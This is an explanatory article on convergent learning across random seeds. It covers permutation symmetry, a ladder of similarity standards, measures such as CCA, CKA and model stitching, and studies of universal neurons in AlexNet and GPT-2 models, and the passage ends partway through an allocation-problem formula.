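# Why Neural Networks Trained from Different Random Seeds Learn Similar Features

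## What does it mean for two networks to learn the same features?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training starts with random values and adjusts them using examples. When researchers train the same network design twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values, the two networks usually perform about equally well. Researchers have been comparing the insides of such pairs for more than a decade, and they often find some of the same internal features in both. For instance, many image classifiers have neurons that respond to curved edges. This raises the separate questions of why a particular training run produced the features it did and why different runs tend to produce similar ones. Both questions depend on what counts as "the same", which can be defined in several ways.

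### Networks, runs and seeds

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers in the sums are the weights, and they are most of what training adjusts. Each sum belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's output for a given input is its activation. If a layer of 500 neurons processes 1,000 images, its activations form a table with 1,000 rows and 500 columns. That table is the layer's representation of those images.

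A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines a feature as a function that gives one number per input. It treats a network's features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, the simplest of which is a single neuron. Its main example is a family of neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because neurons and features do not always match one to one, two networks could have the same features without having the same neurons.

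*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a training run as an architecture (the layout of the layers), a dataset, a task in the form of a score to improve, and a learning rule, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score. The learning rule starts from random weights. The computer generates these and the run's other random choices from a number called the random seed. A new seed changes the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive, but not the architecture, the dataset, the task or the settings of the learning rule.

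### Why comparing weights entry by entry fails

The obvious way to compare two networks is to lay their weights side by side. A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is enough to show what goes wrong:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = 3h₁ + 5h₂

Now swap the two neurons, and let each keep its incoming and outgoing weights:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = 5h₁ + 3h₂

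For the input (4, 1), the first network has activations (3, 0) and the second has (0, 3), and both output 9. Their outputs also match for every other input, because they add the same two terms in a different order. But each of the four incoming weights has the opposite sign from its counterpart, so comparing the weights entry by entry would make the networks look like opposites. Averaging the two networks sets every incoming weight to zero, which makes the output zero for every input.

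Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. Even a layer of ten neurons has more than three million orderings. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Convergent Learning* that the distribution from which starting weights are usually drawn has the same symmetry, so nothing in the set-up favours one ordering over another. If a curve detector is neuron 17 in one run, we have no reason to expect it to be neuron 17 in the next. In ReLU networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the function unchanged.

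For this reason, most comparisons use activations rather than weights. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare the activations they produce.

### A ladder of sameness

The tables can agree more or less closely, and the literature uses at least six standards, which run roughly from lenient to strict.

Under the most lenient definition, two networks have learned the same features if they give the same output for every input. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Equal test scores are much weaker evidence. The four networks that Li and colleagues trained from different seeds classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test images correctly, but two networks with such scores could both be right on as few as about 17% of the images.

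The next criterion is that each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, treating each row of the table as a point in space. For example, a photograph of a spaniel would be closest to the same other spaniel photographs in both. The distances between points may differ. If one neuron gives four inputs the activations 0, 1, 3 and 7, and a neuron in another network gives them 0, 1, 4 and 20, every input still has the same nearest neighbour.

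Two networks have the same representation up to a linear map if a fixed matrix T and a fixed offset a turn one network's activations into the other's, so that z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a for every input x. Weighted sums of one layer's activations can then recover whatever the other layer contains. Two runs of the small language model Pythia-160M come fairly close. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) fitted the best linear map between them and found an average error of 13% of the representation's diameter.

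The rotation standard is stricter because T may only rotate or reflect the cloud of points, not stretch it. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that rotations and reflections aligned independently trained convolutional networks well, but aligned runs of ResNet18, a larger architecture, somewhat less well.

An even stricter standard is that the networks have the same neurons up to reordering, so each neuron has a partner in the other network with the same activation on every input. The two-neuron networks above meet this standard exactly. Li and colleagues found that real networks meet it in part, with near-perfect partners for some neurons and none for others.

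The last standard is that the two networks have the same circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For two circuits to be the same, their components must also be connected in the same way. The induction circuit in language models, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found closely analogous induction circuits in transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and in Mamba, an alternative.

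Nelson and colleagues scored the same pairs of runs by three of these standards, so we can see how much the choice of standard matters. Each number is the average error after the best fit, as a fraction of the representation's diameter. The rotation fits also allow an overall change of scale.

| Pair of runs | Reordering | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
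| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Some decline from left to right is automatic, since a wider choice of maps should not fit worse. Most of the decline comes from allowing rotations rather than only reorderings, and allowing stretching as well adds little. The two ResNet-18 runs therefore share much of their geometry, but their individual neurons match much less well. Part of the gain from rotation may just reflect its flexibility, since a rotation in 500 dimensions has over 120,000 adjustable angles and a reordering has none.

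### Which rungs imply which

Three of these definitions are nested. Every reordering of neurons is a rotation or reflection, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes, and every rotation or reflection is a linear map. Networks with the same neurons therefore have the same representation up to a rotation or reflection, and so also up to a linear map. Rotations and reflections also preserve all distances between inputs in the representation, so they preserve nearest neighbours.

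A linear map can change which inputs are nearest neighbours. Of three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is closest to the first, but if the horizontal axis is stretched tenfold, the third becomes closest. Two networks can also share nearest neighbours without being related by a linear map. The points 0, 1, 3, 7 have the same nearest neighbours as 0, 1, 4, 20, but no linear map takes one set to the other, even with an offset. So matching up to a linear map and sharing nearest neighbours are separate standards, and neither implies the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives a reason for treating rotations as harmless and stretching as a real difference. With the usual Gaussian starting weights, training on rotated activations produces the same distribution of training paths as training on the originals, while training on stretched activations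 produces a different one.

Two networks can match up to a rotation without matching neuron by neuron. Suppose that in one network neuron 1 responds to curves and neuron 2 to fur. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees makes one neuron respond to the sum of curves and fur and the other to their difference. The rotation preserves the information and the distances, but neither neuron responds to curves alone. Whether training can end in either arrangement depends on the nonlinear function. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons only reorders its outputs, while a rotation changes the result. In transformers, no such function acts on the residual stream, a running total that each block of the network reads and adds to. An engineer can therefore rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*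 (McCann, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, reports that nine runs of Pythia-70m differ by such rotations, which are statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that, under some conditions, two networks that agree up to a linear map must also agree neuron by neuron. The proof for ReLU networks uses the kink in the ReLU function. A neuron's activation bends where its summed input crosses zero, and if the next layer uses that neuron, the bend appears there as a change of slope. A linear map that loses no information cannot remove a bend. So if two networks agree up to such maps both before and after the ReLU, their bends must lie in the same places, and each neuron in use must match a neuron in the other network, up to scale. The share of matched neurons in a layer of d neurons is then at least m/d, where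 m is the smallest number that a network of that design must use there to solve the task. If a task needs 400 neurons in a layer of 500, at least 80% match. Real networks almost never agree exactly up to a linear map, so the paper also develops an approximate version. The bound guarantees that most neurons match only when the task is hard enough to require most of the layer.

Matching behaviour is the weakest sign that two networks have learned the same features. The distance between two positive numbers, |x₁ − x₂|, equals both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₂ − x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A network can compute it either way, using different neurons and even a different number of them, and no test of its outputs would distinguish the two methods. Conversely, two networks may agree perfectly at one layer and give different outputs because their later layers differ.

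Circuits do not fit neatly on the ladder. If two entire networks have the same wiring, neuron for neuron and weight for weight after reordering, they are also the same in every other sense. But researchers usually match circuits more loosely, by what the parts do and how they connect, so two networks can share a circuit without having matching neurons. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of the transformer's neurons had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.4, even though the two models had analogous induction circuits. Networks with matching neurons can also have different circuits. If two neurons in an early layer always fire together, a later neuron can draw on one of them in the first run and on the other in the second.

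Networks can converge by one standard of similarity but not by another, so saying that they converge means little without specifying the standard. Simon and colleagues see a general trend towards similarity, but warn that the apparent convergence in recent work depended crucially on how similarity was measured.

### From convergent learning to universality

The phrase "convergent learning" comes from Li and colleagues, who used it for both individual features that are similar between networks and groups of features that span similar subspaces even though the individual neurons differ. They found some of each, along with features that appeared in only one network.

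Five years later, Olah and colleagues proposed a bolder version, the universality hypothesis, which says that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It was the last of their three "speculative claims", and they described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in four families of image classifier. They also identified the main problem with older evidence from correlations, which is that different features can correlate strongly, as a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would. Their remedy was to check whether the weights between the matched features are also the same. If features recur across models, researchers can apply what they learn from one model to others, and could even hope for a "periodic table of visual features". Otherwise, they have to pick a few important models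 to study and start again whenever those change.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles determine a family of possible features and circuits, and that each model learns a somewhat arbitrary selection from it. (Yamins and Nayebi's "weak" and "strong" alignment is a different distinction, between agreement up to a linear map and agreement neuron by neuron.) Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, as in addition on a clock face with 113 hours. The networks consistently used one algorithm, which for the clock means turning each number into a rotation at some frequency, combining the rotations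 and reading off the answer. Which building blocks a network used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied from seed to seed. The researchers took this as compelling evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the wider literature, reached the same conclusion.

Neither strong nor weak universality requires the same neurons to recur, because a feature can be a direction in activation space. Two networks whose representations differ by a rotation could satisfy strong universality in full. Weak universality is trivially true if the family of features is broad enough to include any two networks. In the group tasks, mathematics determines the family, because each finite group has a finite list of building blocks that a network can be checked against, but nobody has such a list for the features of a language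 model.

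## How is the similarity of two networks measured, and what can each measure miss?

Two real networks are almost never exactly the same by any standard, so researchers score how similar they are. Most of these scores are computed from two tables of activations, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A given row must represent the same input in both tables, but the columns don't have to correspond, and one table may have more of them than the other. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first, so that every neuron's average activation is zero.

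The measures differ mainly in what they ignore. If a measure ignores rotations, a network and its rotated copy get a perfect score, and a perfect score is then evidence of sameness up to a rotation but of nothing stricter. Three tiny networks with two neurons each make this easy to check by hand. They give four inputs these activations:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
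| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−10, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |

B is A rotated by 45 degrees. C is A with the first neuron's activations multiplied by ten.

### Matching neurons one to one

The most direct method is to look for each neuron's partner in the other network. Once every column averages zero, the correlation between neuron i of one network and neuron j of the other is

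r = Σ xᵢyⱼ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yⱼ²)

where the sums run over the inputs. It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Li and colleagues computed the correlation between each neuron in a layer of one image classifier and each neuron in the same layer of another, then paired the neurons in two ways. In the looser pairing, each neuron in the first network is matched with its most correlated neuron in the second, and several neurons may share a match. In the stricter pairing, every neuron has a different match, and an algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total correlation. The stricter pairing can make networks look more different than they are. For example, if one network uses six neurons to represent variation among faces and the other represents the same variation with five, the sixth neuron has to be matched with one that is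 almost unrelated to it.

This measure ignores the order of the neurons and the scale of each one, so it tests whether two networks have the same neurons up to reordering. A and C match perfectly. For A and B, the first neurons have activations (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71). Their products sum to 1.41 and the denominator is 2, so r = 0.71. The other three pairs also have r = 0.71 or −0.71. No neuron in B closely matches any neuron in A, even though B is only a rotation of A.

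Correlation could also miss partners whose activations depend on each other in a non-linear way. Li and colleagues checked for this by repeating the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about another's, whether or not the relation is linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

### Canonical correlation

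Testing for agreement up to a linear map means comparing weighted sums of neurons. One option is ordinary regression, which fits each column of X as a weighted sum of the columns of Y and reports the share of variance explained. The answer depends on which network predicts which. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two alike:

1. Choose weights w and s so that the weighted sums Xw and Ys correlate as strongly as possible. Call the correlation ρ₁.
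2. Find the next most correlated pair of sums, requiring each to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network. This gives ρ₂.
3. Continue until the smaller layer has no directions left, and average the ρs.

The ρs are the singular values of Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2), so they can all be computed at once. Σ_X and Σ_Y hold the covariances between neurons within each layer, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between the two layers. The outer factors rescale every direction to the same variance, which is why applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the CCA scores. A, B and C all score 1 against one another.

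The drawback is that a direction with almost no variance counts as much as one that carries most of the activity. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this by applying CCA only to the highest-variance directions, keeping enough to explain 99% of each layer's variance. They argued that the discarded directions are mostly noise. In one image classifier, they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the top 25 directions that SVCCA found, and accuracy barely changed. But low variance does not always mean noise. In network C, the second neuron carries just under 1% of the variance, so SVCCA would drop it and still report a similarity of 1.

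*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) instead weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. The paper tested this on artificial layers with a known shared part and an unrelated noisy part. As noise was added, the plain average fell sharply, while the weighted average barely changed.

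A more basic problem arises when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. With 500 inputs and 500 linearly independent columns, weighted sums of the columns can produce any list of 500 numbers. Two such layers can therefore reproduce each other perfectly, regardless of what either has learned. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that every score that ignores invertible linear maps has this problem.

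### Comparing inputs instead of neurons

The same paper proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which avoids matching neurons altogether. For each network, take the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives two square tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, that record how similar each network makes each pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between those tables, treated as long lists of numbers. In its linear form it simplifies to

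CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A and B, both XᵀX and YᵀY have 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has size √8. The four entries of YᵀX are 1.41 or −1.41, and their squares add up to 8. CKA is therefore 8/8, exactly 1.

CKA can be perfect even when no pair of neurons correlates above 0.71, because the information in one neuron of A can be spread over two neurons in B. The square of 0.71 is about one half, so each neuron in A shares half its variance with one neuron in B and half with the other. Together, the two neurons in B account for all of that variance.

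Rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale don't affect CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. A and C have perfectly matched neurons, yet their CKA is only 0.71.

Procrustes distance tests for the same rung of sameness more literally. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other:

d = min over Q of ‖X/‖X‖ − YQ/‖Y‖‖

Here Q is a rotation or reflection, and the divisions remove overall scale. The distance can range from 0 to about 1.41. It is 0 between A and B and 0.67 between A and C. If the layers have different widths, adding columns of zeros to the narrower one makes the widths equal.

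Mutual nearest neighbours is more lenient about distances. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is that count divided by k, averaged over all inputs. It ignores any change that preserves the lists, so it tests the nearest-neighbour standard directly. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter version, in which a shared neighbour counts in full only if the two networks also agree on its distance. The weight is exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y|/τ), where d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. A small τ makes the test strict, and a very large τ gives the ordinary score. The paper also introduces a counterpart for the overall layout, which joins all the inputs in each network with the shortest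 possible tree of links and counts the links that the two trees share.

The toy networks get these results:

| Measure | Differences it ignores | A and B (rotated) | A and C (stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one correlation | order and scale of neurons | 0.71 | 1 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0 | 0.67 |
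| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | any change that keeps the neighbour lists | 1 | 0.75 |

C is the perfect copy of A under neuron matching, while B is the perfect copy under CKA. Both results are correct because the two measures use different standards of sameness.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proposes a sanity check for similarity measures. If two networks differ only in their starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. Across ten small image classifiers, linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, and the best version of SVCCA 15.1%. Guessing would give about 10%. In transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well. The check also tests how well a measure distinguishes layers, which is not quite the same as how accurately it measures the amount of agreement.

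CKA in particular gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, so two networks can score highly while agreeing on only a few directions. The layer just before the output of those classifiers had 64 neurons, but the shared part had only about ten dimensions, and the task had ten classes.

### What would unrelated networks score?

A perfect CKA score means little if it could easily arise by chance, as it can with only four inputs. Shuffling the rows of B's table while leaving A's unchanged pairs A's activations for one photograph with B's activations for another. The four rows have 24 possible orders. CKA is still exactly 1 for eight of them and 0.5 for the other sixteen, an average of 0.67.

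Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend a shuffled baseline of this kind for every measure. They reshuffle the inputs many times and take a high percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold. The calibrated score is (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), and scores below the threshold count as zero.

The baseline matters most for wide layers. Two unrelated neurons rarely have a correlation of exactly zero over a finite set of inputs, and CKA adds up the squares of these small chance correlations over every pair of neurons. The number of pairs grows with the square of the width, while the denominator of CKA grows more slowly. Gröger and colleagues show that two unrelated layers with d neurons each have a CKA of roughly d/n on n inputs when n is much larger than d. With 100 equally variable, uncorrelated neurons per layer and 1,000 inputs,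 that is about 0.1. Wider networks can therefore appear more similar just because they are wider. Procrustes distance has the same bias.

The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours, k/(n − 1), depends on the number of inputs but not on width. The score itself also depends on the number of inputs. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* gives an example from work by Koepke and colleagues on vision and language models. The rate at which two models agreed on an input's single nearest neighbour fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to about 0.001 with 15 million, because more candidates give the models more ways to disagree. But the chance level fell much further, from about 0.001 to less than one in ten million.

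Reporting only the best-scoring pair of layers also inflates similarity scores. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have many more chances to produce a high score by chance. Researchers can correct for this by searching all the layer pairs again after every shuffle and keeping the best score each time, so that the baseline includes the same selection. These corrections affect some published claims of convergence much more than others, and You et al. dispute how to interpret the difference.

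Shuffling cannot rule out similarity that comes from the inputs themselves. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will usually produce similar activations in any network, even an untrained one, so two untrained networks can score well above the shuffled baseline. To find out what training contributes, researchers need a second baseline from networks with the same architecture and random weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones.

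### Model stitching

All these scores compare activations without measuring how the rest of the network uses them. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites benchmark tests in which such scores barely responded to changes that badly damaged a network's accuracy, or responded strongly to changes that didn't affect it. Model stitching instead tests whether one network can use another's representation.

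Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, cut two trained networks at the same depth. They then ran the inputs through the first part of B, a small connecting layer s, and the remaining part of A:

stitched output = A_late(s(B_early(x)))

They froze both parts and trained only the stitching layer s on the original task. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the error of A on its own. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing A's early layers with B's lowers accuracy by 3 points, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

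The choice of s determines which differences the test ignores. If s may only reorder neurons, stitching tests whether the two networks have the same neurons. If s may be any linear map, it tests whether their representations match up to a linear map, though only in the directions that the rest of A uses. Adding 1,000 neurons of pure noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a linear stitch can discard the noise. For image classifiers, Bansal and colleagues used a more limited map that treats every position in the image alike. Scrambling the pixels does not affect CKA, but this map cannot undo it.

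They found that image classifiers trained from different seeds could be stitched together at every layer, with at most about 3 points of extra error. They conjectured that this holds for nearly all solutions that ordinary training reaches. To check whether the connecting layer alone could explain the result, they also stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The extra error was high, especially at later layers. When they instead retrained the whole upper part of the network, the test could fail to distinguish trained early layers from random ones. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise suggests stitching from a random network to estimate how much the connecting layer learns by itself.

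This control shows that a simple stitch cannot turn just any representation into a useful one, but it does not show that two networks have the same features whenever a stitch between them works. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. If a classifier's early layers detect edges and textures, a late layer from another network is an odd substitute for them. They suspected that the stitch was producing some other representation that happened to lead to the right answers.

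Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, produced a much starker case. They trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to classify plain patches of colour. Then they stitched the colour network's early layers into the digit network, and trained and tested the connecting layer on colour patches. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. The results were just as good when they replaced the colour network's activations with ten random vectors, one per class, with some noise around each.

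This happens because a linear map can send ten linearly independent vectors to any ten targets. If the first network has already gathered its inputs into ten tight clusters, the stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the second network gives the desired answer. The colour network has separated the classes perfectly, using a cue that the digit network never learned, so it passes the test. A random network fails because it has not separated the classes, so the untrained control would not have revealed the problem.

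I think Smith and colleagues' result undermines the inference from a good stitch to shared features, but not every use of stitching.

 

Two runs that differ only in seed have the same data and task, so they probably rely on more similar cues than a colour classifier and a digit classifier do. The low penalty is consistent with this, but it would also be low if the two runs separated the same classes by different cues. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a good connecting map.

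Fitting the connecting layer to the task's labels can be too forgiving. One response is to leave the task out of the fitting. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a least-squares fit, which makes the connecting layer's output as close as possible to the activations the receiving network would have produced itself. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that this can be too strict, because it penalises mismatches in directions that the later layers never use.

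Their own method tests whether the two networks are insensitive to the same differences between inputs. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network gives it almost the same activations as the original image. The result may look nothing like that image to a person, and the second network may give it very different activations. They then fit the connecting layer on these artificial inputs, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and test the stitched network on real images. If both networks rely on the same cues, the second should respond to each artificial input much as it does to the original, so the stitched network should also work on real images. Otherwise, the layer is fitted to targets that are wrong for real images, and the stitched network does badly on them.

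With this method, networks that relied on different information no longer looked misleadingly alike. Networks trained to resist small input changes designed to fool them were also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective standard for a meaningful similarity score, so they judge the method by whether it gives the expected answer when they know which cues each network uses.

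## Do individual neurons recur from seed to seed?

Some neurons recur from seed to seed, but how many depends on the type of network and the layer. In the first layer of one image classifier, most neurons had a recognisable match in a second run. In the language model GPT-2, at most about one neuron in twenty has one.

### The 2015 experiment

To study this question, Li and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting weights. Each had nearly the same architecture as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional, meaning each neuron applies the same small filter at every position in the image. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another.

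In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. The image patches that most strongly activated the two neurons of a top pair looked almost the same. Good partners were much rarer in deeper layers:

| Layer | Neurons | Share with no partner above 0.5 | Error of a fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
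| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

The last column comes from a more permissive test, which predicts each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons. A weighted sum that predicted nothing would have an error of about 0.5.

A neuron without a partner may still carry information that the other network has. For example, one network might use six neurons for the variation among faces while the other uses five. Or suppose one network has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, a and b, and a third that responds to their sum, while the other network has a and b but no neuron for the sum. The third neuron correlates at 0.71 with each of the other network's a and b, and adding those two reproduces it exactly. But one-to-one matching pairs a with a and b with b, so it has to pair the third neuron with whatever neuron is left.

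To allow for this, the researchers refitted the linear maps with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons from one network was enough to predict a neuron in the other, with an error of 0.235. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons was enough, and the error rose only from 0.372 to 0.392. Small groups of neurons therefore spanned much the same subspace in both networks, although the individual neurons pointed in different directions within it. The researchers also clustered neurons from both networks by correlation. The clusters often contained different numbers of neurons from each network. For example, one cluster had four neurons for green objects from one network and three from the other.

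Neurons matched by correlation could still differ in how strongly they activated, because correlation ignores differences in average activation. A second-layer neuron that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar neurons in two others averaged about 27.

Li and colleagues could not fully explain the poor linear fits in layers 3 to 5. A mild penalty reduced the fourth layer's error from 0.478 to 0.423. A penalty cannot improve the best possible fit to the data used for fitting, so the unpenalised map had probably either not finished training or fitted noise. These fits are weak evidence that deep layers really differ between networks, since Bansal and colleagues later stitched image classifiers together at every layer with little loss of accuracy.

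### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, at each of two sizes, small and medium. They recorded neuron activations over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The neurons came from the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

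For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by luck. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer:

excess correlation = (best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

They averaged this excess over the four models and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5, though they claimed no principled basis for that cut-off. If single neurons had no special status, random mixtures of neurons would match just as well and the excess would be close to zero.

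In a GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. A neuron with a good match in one run usually had one in the others. For the average neuron, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.05 in correlation.

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally respond very strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Neurons in the most common family each respond to a particular word or word fragment and are mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a universal neuron that responds most to the letter itself and somewhat less to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada.

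In later layers, almost all universal neurons change the probability of some group of next tokens. For instance, one makes tokens with an opening bracket less likely. Neurons that raise the probability of a group become more common from about the middle of the network, but neurons that lower it outnumber them at the very end. This pattern was nearly the same in all five GPT-2 medium models.

The researchers also searched the weights directly for neurons with unusual roles. Forcing one neuron in the final layer to higher values made the model's next-token predictions less certain but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. Other neurons could effectively switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, by directing its attention to the first token.

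Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model. For example, one GPT-2 model had 105 neurons that responded to the start of a text. Different runs could easily have different numbers of such duplicates, which is the same problem as with the six and five face neurons. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does.

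### Where the figures stand now

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. The universal share was 4.74% after 100,000 steps and 5.71% after 300,000, three quarters of the way through training. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. At 300,000 steps, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 cut the share to 2.41%. The study used only 5 million tokens and applied the cut-off to each pair of models separately, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%.

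More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, about 94% of the MLP neurons barely affect its predictions, which is surprising enough to need independent confirmation.

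The pattern in larger models is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, and suggested that the share might shrink with model size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score itself could produce this difference. If the best match among random mixtures improves with size faster than the best match among real neurons, the excess of the second over the first falls, even though the neurons match no worse than before.

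Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted a pair of neurons as shared if each was the other's most correlated neuron. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion, the number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many shared ones, so the fraction that is shared is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and no such trend.

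These comparisons were between model families such as Pythia and OPT, which differ in more than their seeds. Two neurons can also be each other's best match even when their correlation is fairly low. The study is therefore better evidence about the trend than about the percentage of neurons that recur when only the seed changes.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. A neuron devoted to one feature should look the same in every run that has the feature, while a neuron that mixes many features can mix them differently in each run.

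They turned this into a simple allocation problem. The feature of rank r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network has a total budget for isolation proportional to its number of neurons N:

maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

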